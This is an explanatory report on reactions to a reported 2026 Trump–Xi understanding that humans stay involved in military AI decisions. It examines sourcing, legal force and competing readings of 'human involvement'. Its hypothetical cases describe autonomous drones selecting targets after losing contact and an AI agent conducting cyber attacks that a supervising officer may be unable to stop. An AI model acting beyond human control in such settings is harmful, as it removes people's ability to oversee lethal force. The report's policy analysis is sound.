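# Expert and press reactions to the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

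## What was said after the Shenzhen meeting, and how it was reported

On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI). The two presidents had met the day before in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Over the next two weeks, reporters and analysts tried to establish what the two men had committed to and whether "agreed" was the right word. "Understanding" is a safer term than "pact" or "treaty" because Bessent named no document.

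Military AI was already in the news. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an October programme from the Chinese state broadcaster on whether US–China relations over AI had reached a turning point, noted that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had signed a strategy early in the year for an "AI-first" fighting force. It also cited a CNN report of 19 September about a near miss at sea. A chatbot used by US intelligence analysts had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, leading the Americans to believe the ship was carrying nuclear material. They were already preparing to intercept and board it when an officer rechecked the intelligence, found that AI had helped to write it, and caught the error. Chinese state television has its own reasons for dwelling on an American mistake, but the story shows why governments talk about keeping a person in the decision chain.

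### What each man said about AI

The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, and a three-way session with Vladimir Putin was also scheduled. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported for The Straits Times that it was the two leaders' third meeting of 2026. They had met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, where the results included promises to talk about the risks of AI, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Disputes over trade and advanced chips were unresolved, but the tone was warm. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem".

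Expectations on AI were modest before the meeting. On its eve, Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, described a speech in which Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. US officials had told CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. One risk analyst thought an AI security hotline was possible. It would have let the two governments contact each other in an emergency without limiting what either military may do.

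Before he met Xi, Trump spoke to APEC members in Shenzhen about the damage regulation might do to AI. He vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*. He called AI "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and said that "we have to be careful, we have to cherish it".

Xi's words come from a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side need not endorse. A joint statement is stronger evidence because all the governments concerned have approved and published the same text. The readout here is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a report that the state news agency Xinhua filed on the afternoon of the meeting (Yang and Wang, 2026). In it, Xi tells Trump that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more,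 guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This single sentence on AI does not mention weapons or armed forces, and it comes at the end of a long paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

The Chinese account presents even the general principle of human control of AI, with no military clause attached, as a proposal from Xi rather than a joint commitment. Yang and Wang report what Xi said, then what Trump said, and then, in a separate paragraph, what "both sides" concluded. The only commitment in that last paragraph is to draw up an action plan for what the two governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Human control of AI appears earlier, as something Xi thinks the two countries should do.

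Xi had already stated this principle when the two men met at the White House on 24 September, eight weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. Li and Yan (2026) report in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") that Xi called for humans to keep control of AI technology and for the two countries to prevent its misuse together. The November version adds the word "always" and a mention of safety risks. Because Xi was restating an earlier position, his Shenzhen sentence alone is poor evidence that anything changed there.

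Bessent's account is much more specific. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by the Singapore news site AsiaOne, quotes him telling CNBC that the two leaders "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) He immediately added a further condition, that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". When he argued that competition between the two countries would not disturb the arrangement, he described it differently, as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

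The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part. The other two cover only major ones, and Bessent did not say which decisions count as major. Reuters' reporters summarised him as saying that the understanding required human involvement "and other safeguards", but they quoted nothing that specifies the other safeguards. Bessent introduced his third version with "when it says that both sides agree", which could refer to a written text. But the story mentions no such text, and people are often careless with pronouns on live television, so the phrase is weak evidence that one exists.

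It was also a small part of an interview in which Bessent discussed tariffs, the chips that the American company Nvidia may sell to China, and a spying scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive. He said US laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks. He evidently saw no conflict between keeping that lead and sharing a rule on military decisions.

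Trump had talked about regulating AI, and Xi about controlling it in general. Bessent was the one who used "agreed" and "military" in the same sentence. Before he did, the press had described the two leaders as taking different positions on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published a few hours after the meeting, contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

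Trump's speech does not disprove Bessent's claim. A president can protect the AI industry by refusing international rules for companies and still accept a limit on what the forces he commands hand over to machines. But people who followed the statements of 19 November had little reason to expect the claim.

### What "SI" refers to

Bessent was using "superintelligence" (SI) in the official American sense, which covers all AI, including the systems that armed forces use today. The understanding as he described it therefore applies to those systems too. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" throughout the US government, which would no longer recognise the older term, CCTV reported. Trump said that "artificial" suggests something fake, whereas this technology is real. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually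 means a system that exceeds human ability across the board, so a reader could mistake the understanding Bessent described for a rule about machines that do not yet exist.

American officials were already using the new term "super intelligence" before the order, when they presented the results of Xi's visit to Washington. A reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it, and Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) gives the ministry's answer, dated 26 September, that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. Chinese state reporters have since changed the term they attribute to Trump. In their September readout he speaks of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). In the Shenzhen readout he names "super intelligence" (超级智能) as a field for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence".

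The Chinese writers took care to give each president his own vocabulary, and they recorded an American wish to cooperate on AI. A shared rule on military decisions would have fitted naturally beside that wish.

### Whether Chinese officials repeated the military clause

The readout came out more than a day before Bessent spoke, so it could not have answered him. The Reuters story on his remarks began to appear on news sites after one o'clock on Saturday morning in Beijing. A later occasion is therefore a fairer test of whether China responded to him.

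At the Chinese defence ministry's monthly press conference on 26 November, a reporter brought up the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would now welcome a visit from the US defence secretary (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that the two militaries were keeping up regular dialogue and that their relations were stable overall. Chen said China was ready to work with the United States to carry out the "important consensus" of the two heads of state. Another reporter asked about Trump's statement to Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, and Chen answered that there is only one China. Chen did not mention AI in either reply.

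"Important consensus" is a stock phrase that could include an understanding on military AI, if there is one, but could just as well mean only the action plan in the readout. Chen had no need to be more precise, since the question was about a ministerial visit. A fair reading is that the spokesman passed up a chance to confirm the military clause but did not deny it.

Two facts in the same transcript suggest, but do not prove, that there was no commitment on military AI. The defence minister, Dong Jun, whose department would be subject to any such rule, was not in Shenzhen because he was travelling in Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November. Xi could still have made a commitment without him, since Xi heads the armed forces. From 18 to 20 November, as the presidents met, American and Chinese officers were in Shanghai for their annual talks on military safety at sea. Chen's summary of those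 talks covers encounters between ships and aircraft, a review of the code of conduct for them, and topics for 2027. It does not mention AI either, though AI was unlikely to come up at a naval meeting with a fixed agenda.

Beijing has been quick to confirm Bessent's claims about AI before. After the May summit, he described what the leaders had said about AI before the Chinese government did. Within a week, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two heads of state had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as Malay Mail (2026) reported. Chinese state media also discuss military uses of AI. In its October programme, CCTV reminded viewers that the Chinese and American presidents had affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military uses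 of AI prudently.

Given that record, the absence of a military clause from the readout and from Chen's two answers is somewhat significant. It would be more significant if Beijing had an obvious motive for silence, but it is hard to think of one. Xi calls for AI to remain always under human control, so China would lose nothing by saying that this includes the army. Perhaps Chinese officials thought Xi's general sentence already covered the point, and Bessent spelled out the military consequence because it would interest television viewers more. Perhaps the leaders discussed it too loosely for a Chinese drafter to write down. A one-line statement from a Foreign Ministry spokesman, like Guo's in May, would settle whether Beijing shares the American account.

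Both governments' versions also call for caution because each gave prominence to something the other side had supposedly conceded. Xinhua reported Trump's words on Taiwan, which Beijing wanted to hear. Bessent, just back from a trip he was defending as a success, announced Xi's agreement on military AI. This doesn't make either report false, but Bessent had an interest in a claim he listed among his president's achievements, and he was describing what a foreign leader had accepted.

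### One interview and its headlines

The story appeared in many outlets that weekend, and most of the coverage came from one brief CNBC interview. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported the interview for Reuters, and eight other outlets ran their text. AsiaOne used the same headline. Military Times, an American newspaper for service members, kept the byline and shared the story with five sister titles: Air Force Times, Army Times, Marine Corps Times, Navy Times and Defense News. The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 also kept the headline but credited the piece to Reuters (2026).

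Other outlets reworked the material. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, is a paraphrase that changes "military decisions" to "military choices" and "agreement" to "accord", which sounds more like a treaty. In Dubai, Al Bayan credited "agencies" for its version, *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* (2026). The Arabic headline means that Trump and Xi agreed to keep military AI decisions in human hands, which is much stronger than having a human "involved".

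| Version | Online (GMT) | Headline | Source named in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Bayan | 20 Nov, 17:36 | Trump and Xi agreed to keep military AI decisions in human hands (translated) | None |
| The News International | 20 Nov, 17:43 | Reuters' wording, with "Here's why" in place of "Bessent says" | None |
| Reuters, on bdnews24 | 20 Nov, 17:51 | Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says | Bessent |
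| Lawder and Chiacu, in Military Times | 20 Nov, 17:54 | The same | Bessent |
| AsiaOne | 21 Nov, 07:04 | The same | Bessent |

The Reuters headline ended with "Bessent says", so it reported a statement by an American official, and that statement is on record. Within minutes of the story's appearance, two newsrooms had dropped those words from the headline. Their versions reported an agreement between two heads of state, for which Bessent's statement was the evidence. Both newsrooms attributed the claim to Bessent in their opening sentence, but many people read only the headline, and the difference between the two versions is easy to miss in a search result or on a phone screen.

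It is reasonable for small newsrooms to reprint Reuters, since they cannot send someone to every interview, and the quotations leave little doubt about what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC. But the number of outlets does not show how well established the understanding is, because eight copies of the same text are no better evidence than one of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

The headlines also leaned towards Bessent's broadest version of the rule. "Military AI decisions should involve humans" sets no threshold, and his qualification about "major" actions and operations appears further down in the Reuters story.

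On 28 November, eight days after the interview, the technology site TechRadar published *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The article had several headlines for different channels, some more cautious than others. In one, the two leaders "agree AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own". The headline for Apple's news service begins "US government says Trump and Xi both believe" and goes on to mention human involvement in military decisions. That wording is the most cautious in all of this coverage and arguably the most accurate. It attributes the claim to the US government, and "both believe" requires only that the two men hold the same opinion, while "agreed" requires some exchange between them.

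TechRadar's summary line also states that humans must stay "in the loop". Bessent did not use that phrase in the remarks Reuters quoted, and to specialists it means that the system cannot act until a person approves. "Involved" is a weaker requirement. The word "strikes", on the other hand, makes the commitment narrower, since a military action need not be an attack. Small substitutions like these are normal in journalism, but without a published text, readers can't tell which version Trump and Xi would recognise.

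The main thing Udinmwen added was the complaint, in the headline, that "neither side has explained how it will actually work". To explain it, the two governments would first have to settle which of Bessent's statements applies, because a rule for any military decision would commit their armies to something very different from a rule for major operations.

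## Whether an unwritten understanding is an agreement

Behind the complaint from Udinmwen is a larger gap: the two governments have produced no text that both accept. A critic could argue from that gap in three steps:

1. The two governments published no text of the understanding.
2. Without a text, nobody can know its terms.
3. A commitment with unknown terms constrains no one.

Trump and Xi may have agreed to something that matters even without a written text, though the argument against unwritten understandings is partly right. Governments have kept promises that they never published, and an international court once held a country to its foreign minister's spoken statement. Governments can also publish a text and commit themselves to very little, as Trump, Xi and Putin did in Shenzhen on the same day.

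### How governments record their promises

The usual forms differ mainly in who is on record as agreeing to the wording. In the table, a "political" commitment is one that a government promises to keep but is not legally bound by.

| Form | Whose consent is on record | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Every party's, to one text | Legal | New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons until February 2026 |
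| Joint statement | Every party's, to one text | Usually political | The "Declaration toward Peace" by Trump, Xi and Putin, November 2026 |
| Matching readouts | Each government's, to its own summary, with the same commitment in both | Usually political | Joe Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons, November 2024 |
| Oral assurance reported by one side | Only the reporting government's | Depends on proof and on what the speakers intended | Bessent on military AI, November 2026 |

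The public record supports only an oral assurance reported by one side. Reuters quoted Bessent without citing any document or Chinese confirmation, and the Chinese readout includes a general sentence from Xi about human control but no military clause. The White House also published a fact sheet on the trip on 20 November, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). Because it is one government's account, any line in it on military AI would establish the American wording but not show that Xi accepted it.

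So the first step in the critic's argument is correct if "text" means a joint text. But both governments probably have a private written record of what the two men said, since officials normally take notes when presidents meet.

The same two governments had produced matching accounts only eight weeks earlier. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after Xi's visit to Washington, both announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, but it showed that Beijing shared the commitment.

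In another claim from that visit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, not that it would adopt it.

That episode suggests one way to reconcile the accounts of Shenzhen. Xi may have repeated that humans must control AI, an American may have added that this includes armed forces, and Xi may not have objected. U.S. officials could have taken that as agreement. This is a guess, and Beijing did confirm what Bessent said in May about an AI dialogue. But the September case shows that the administration can say the two sides "agreed" when the Chinese version describes something weaker.

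### When a spoken promise binds

An agreement can have legal force without a signed document. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on the subject, covers only written agreements, but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force unwritten ones have. The best-known example is a dispute between Denmark and Norway over Eastern Greenland, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1933.

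In July 1919 Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland. Its envoy raised the matter with the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, and indicated that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. Ihlen answered eight days later that his government "would not make any difficulties" over Greenland. In 1931 Norway nevertheless proclaimed sovereignty over part of the east coast, and Denmark went to court. The judges found for Denmark, partly because it had long exercised authority over the island. They also held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway, because he gave it as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, in reply to another state's envoy, and on a matter within his responsibilities.

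A president has at least as much authority to commit a country as a foreign minister, so Trump and Xi could have bound their countries orally in Shenzhen, as Ihlen bound Norway. But it is hard to prove that they did. Ihlen wrote down his own reply, so the evidence came from the government that the promise bound. Nobody on the Chinese side has supplied anything similar about military AI. Bessent's account is better evidence of an American commitment than of a Chinese one, because an official has less reason to invent a limit on his own country's forces than on another country's.

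The speaker must also intend to commit the state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the older court's successor, held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France had signed nothing, but its president and ministers had announced the decision publicly, and the judges concluded that they intended the commitment to be binding. The judges also said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly. Bessent was on television recounting a conversation, and the Treasury is not responsible for the armed forces, so it would be hard to argue that his remarks were a binding pledge.

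The International Court of Justice is unlikely to rule on the question because neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. A U.S. statute, the Case–Zablocki Act, offers a more practical test. It requires the executive branch to report binding international agreements to Congress and to put oral ones in writing. If the administration thinks Trump took on a legal duty in Shenzhen, it should send Congress a written version. If it sends none, it probably regards the understanding as political.

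### Promises whose terms only the parties know

The critic's other two steps do not distinguish between the people who made a promise and everyone else. Outsiders cannot learn the terms of an unpublished understanding, but the leaders who made it may know the terms and feel bound by them.

The Cuban missile crisis produced the classic example of an unwritten understanding. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the US would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. The Soviets had to keep this secret, and when the ambassador brought a letter recording the promise, Kennedy handed it back. The Americans had dismantled the missiles by the following April. The promise constrained the US government even though the public knew none of its terms.

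Kennedy's promise is a real counterexample, but it concerned a single act, which the president could order and the Soviets could see for themselves. The Shenzhen understanding, as a rule about people and military AI, would have to govern two large armed forces for years. The officers who buy the systems and the commanders who use them would have to follow it, and they can't follow a rule they have never seen. Trump and Xi could solve this without publishing anything, by each issuing orders to his own forces, but neither is known to have done so.

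It is also unclear whether Trump and Xi share an understanding at all. AI was one of many items in a short meeting, and nobody can be confident that Xi has any of Bessent's versions of the rule in mind. The possibility that the leaders never settled the terms matters more than the secrecy of those terms.

### What Biden and Xi put on record in Lima

Two years earlier, on 16 November 2024, Xi had discussed a similar subject with Biden at the APEC summit in Lima. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He added that "it will be reflected in the readout", according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan and Bessent were both officials describing a conversation between presidents, but only Sullivan referred reporters to a written text.

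According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), "the two leaders" affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The phrase "the two leaders" is important because the drafters kept it for points they presented as common ground, while much of the document reports what Biden alone underscored, welcomed or condemned.

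China's official summary also included the point about human control of nuclear weapons, Pakistan's Dawn reported at the time, so evidence of the commitment does not rest on Sullivan's word alone. It was the first time China had taken this position, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). An analysis from Australia's Lowy Institute found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's, and that human control of nuclear weapons was the one notable development.

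The same analysis contains a point in Bessent's favour. The Chinese readout from Lima quoted Xi in the first person, so its drafters may have copied parts of it from his speech. If Chinese officials build readouts around a leader's prepared remarks, they could easily leave out an unscripted exchange on military AI. The lack of a military clause in the Shenzhen readout would then be weaker evidence that no such exchange took place.

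The Lima promise was easy to make. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Sullivan said it did not arise from any fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He called it a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

A rule covering every major military action would require far more of two armed forces that are adopting AI. The drafters would have more reason to put it in writing but also more to argue about, which may be why no joint wording has appeared.

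The nuclear promise appears to stand. Neither government is known to have withdrawn it, Xi is still in office, and Chinese state television was reminding viewers of it in October 2026. It is less secure on the American side, because one president's political commitment does not legally bind the next. Bessent's remarks help a little, since an administration that wants a human involved in all major military actions must also want one involved in a nuclear strike. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, it includes the Lima promise and extends it to conventional war.

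### The Declaration toward Peace

Trump, Xi and Putin did publish a joint text on 19 November. The American version is the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and China and Russia distributed their own, with the countries in a different order. Stevenson (2026), in *Trump, Putin, Xi release 4-point Declaration toward Peace following trilateral meeting*, reproduced its four points:

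- The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products, and they reaffirmed the importance of stable energy flows.
- They called state consent and the immunity of state officials paramount, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

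None of the four points mentions AI. Xiaodon Liang's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists other subjects from the Chinese readout and Putin's press conference, but these were regional conflicts, freedom of navigation, the law of the sea and the criminal court. This counts only slightly against Bessent, because he was describing something between Trump and Xi that didn't involve Putin. Still, the three leaders left out the Lima promise, which would have fitted naturally beside the vow against nuclear war.

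Reviewers criticized the declaration and its nuclear clauses, not the understanding on military AI. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, called the nuclear passage "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kimball compared it with a statement the same three countries issued with France and Britain in January 2022. That statement contained the same vow and also named "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", which the Shenzhen text does not. The promised dialogue was not new either, since the five countries have had a formal one since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wanted the leaders to have their diplomats and experts work on detailed proposals, starting with a freeze on the size of their nuclear forces.

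In a harsher, line-by-line reading for Newsweek, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) judged that everything the three men agreed on would fit on an index card, which probably belonged in the trash. The declaration names no current war, and the nuclear dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Croucher contrasted the declaration with the joint statement from the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, which named Afghanistan, Cambodia and the Iran–Iraq War and welcomed an agreement to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals.

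Croucher also doubted that the signatories would accept the plain meaning of their own words. Trump endorsed the immunity of state officials in writing ten months after US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. The US government responds that it stopped recognising Maduro as Venezuela's president in 2019. A government can thus endorse a principle in writing and still decide for itself whom it covers. It could likewise accept a written rule on "major" military actions and decide for itself which actions are major.

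Knapp (2026) gave a hostile verdict on the meeting and its text in the title *A Declaration ‘of Intent To Cling to Power,’ Not ‘Toward Peace’*. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) left open whether the meeting would be a turning point in history or a "quickly forgotten photo op".

The best reply to the critics is that vague pledges can last. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and leaders were still repeating it 41 years later. It has given governments a common standard to cite against one another. But governments can repeat it without acting with restraint. Croucher pointed out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after joining the 2022 statement, and then began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

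Publication alone would not have made the understanding on military AI precise or effective, but it would have let outsiders compare what the leaders said with what they accepted. Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026) makes this comparison for the declaration. Trump spoke in his televised remarks of reducing the number of nuclear weapons, while the joint text with Xi and Putin commits the three countries only to talks on risk and proliferation.

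Stevenson's article shows the same benefit on a smaller scale. Stevenson writes in the opening sentence that the leaders committed to more talks about nuclear disarmament, a commitment that is not in the declaration. Readers can catch the mistake because the article prints the four points further down. They have no such text for checking Bessent's account of what Xi accepted.

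## What "a human being involved" could mean

A published text would settle little if its central phrase were "a human being involved". Udinmwen's complaint applies to the phrase itself, because Bessent did not say who must be involved, at what stage of an operation, or what that person must be able to do. The human could be a president who orders a campaign or a sailor beside an off switch, and these roles would limit a machine in very different ways.

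### In the loop and on the loop

Specialists describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which an armed force finds a target, decides whether to attack it and attacks. A human in the loop must approve before the system can act, while a human on the loop watches it act by itself and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and may have a human on the loop or none.

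The US rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, use different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, this category roughly matches "human in the loop". "Human on the loop" is closest to what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised weapon, which still counts as autonomous under the directive.

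That classification makes Bessent's wording ambiguous. He said that SI should not be "autonomous" for major military actions. A Pentagon lawyer could conclude that he had ruled out even a system with a supervisor, while most television viewers would assume that such a system isn't autonomous.

A weapon's category also depends on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon if the procedure didn't require the operator to make that decision.

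### Three readings

The phrases that Reuters quoted from Bessent refer to different points in an operation. An operation is "launched" only at the beginning, so a general who gives the order and leaves the rest to software would satisfy that wording. "Any military decisions" covers much more of the operation, because choosing each target is a military decision. Taken literally, it also covers a program's decision to reroute fuel trucks, though Trump and Xi presumably didn't mean to require human approval for that. The ban on autonomy in "major military actions" could apply to the start of an action or to everything that happens during it.

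There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these phrases into a rule:

- **Start:** a person decides to begin the operation, and the system may do the rest.
- **Approval:** a person approves each strike before it happens, which puts a human in the loop.
- **Stop:** a person can halt the system while it is operating, which puts a human on the loop.

The start rule is very weak. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon selects targets "once activated", and somebody has to activate it, so every such weapon has a human involved at the start. The rule would mainly exclude a system that could begin a war by itself, for example by launching missiles in response to a false alarm. That is worth excluding, but most people would take keeping humans in charge of military AI to mean much more.

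### Four cases

Four invented cases show how much depends on the choice of rule.

A destroyer enters a strait within range of hostile missiles, and its captain sets the ship's defence gun to automatic. The gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires within seconds, while an officer at a console can order a ceasefire.

An operator launches an attack drone towards a column of vehicles. Jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's software searches the area, picks out a truck that the operator has never seen, and attacks it.

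A commander instructs an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out steps by itself, to disable an enemy's air-defence network. Overnight, the agent looks for weaknesses, breaks into computers and decides which ones to shut down while an officer follows its log.

Software proposes 80 targets for air strikes. An officer approves all of them at 20 seconds each, which takes under 27 minutes.

That pace comes from an allegation about the war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, in interviews for *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine, that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by an AI system, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

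| Case | Does a person start it? | Does a person approve each strike? | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on automatic | Yes | No | Yes, but with only seconds to react |
| Drone that loses its link | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber operation by an AI agent | Yes | No | Only if the officer understands the log and can still reach the agent |
| Officer approving 80 targets | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it is too late to recall the weapons |

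All four cases pass the start rule, so it cannot separate careful uses of AI from reckless ones.

The approval rule gives the oddest results. It forbids the ship's gun, which protects a crew from an object that is almost certainly hostile when there is no time for discussion, but permits the officer's 80 approvals, although people may die because of a list he has barely read. Few navies would accept a rule that disarmed their ships in this way. Automatic guns can still hit the wrong target. During an exercise in 1996, one on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the two crew members survived only because they ejected. Even so, the approval rule is flawed because it requires a person to be present without ensuring that they do the job they are there to do.

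The stop rule is the only one that singles out the drone, and it would deny armies a capability they badly want. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the radio link is the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Without it, most crash or drift off course. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to let a drone choose its own targets, and it also stops the operator from calling the drone back.

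If the operator in the drone story had selected the truck before the link failed, the drone would have passed the approval rule, even though nobody could stop it. Something similar happened in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and complete its attack after losing the signal. Ordinary "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explained. An operator approves the target, and the missile then finds its own way.

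Specialists disagree about whether the original version of the drone case has already happened. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, a drone deployed in 2025, as reportedly able to find, select and attack a target with no operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, although the V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, however, they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". An earlier dispute concerns the Turkish Kargu-2, which may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link. Its manufacturer denies that it was fully autonomous. Since researchers can't agree on what to call these weapons, two rival armies are unlikely to share a definition unless they negotiate one.

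The word "major" is also ambiguous. One burst from a ship's gun or one drone is plainly minor. Eighty air strikes in quick succession are a major operation, but each strike alone might not be. A government that counted each strike separately could keep almost everything below the threshold. Measuring by consequences would be more sensible. Spiderweb, for example, used small quadcopters, cheap by military standards, to attack Russian long-range bombers. But commanders often learn the consequences too late.

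### What the United States already requires

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any category of weapon or specify what level of judgment is appropriate. According to a 2016 American statement to the United Nations cited by Just Security, the United States deliberately left the level unspecified because it varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

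The procedures are much more specific. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before any unit receives them. The armed services must test the weapons under realistic conditions and train the operators. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' reviews when the military need is urgent.

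Much of the human judgement in this system therefore takes place in offices, years before combat. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told reporters that senior reviewers were still "ultimately making the call on these systems" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A person who approved a weapon's design is in some sense "involved" in its later attacks, but surely not in the sense Bessent wanted to convey to viewers.

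Any conclusion that depends on the 2023 text of the directive could already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the stop rule. It also accuses America's competitors, without naming China, of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Less than six months later, Bessent was presenting Xi as a partner on human oversight of military AI.

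Some members of Congress expected the update to weaken the rules. The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, published a letter warning against any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill that would write limits on autonomous weapons and military AI into law. The House version covers many of the same issues but leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither was certain to pass. Although these concerns predate Shenzhen and are about American policy rather than reactions to the understanding, they show why an American promise of human involvement would matter in the United States as well as in Beijing.

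### What China already rejects

China set out its position in a working paper that it submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. It divided such weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
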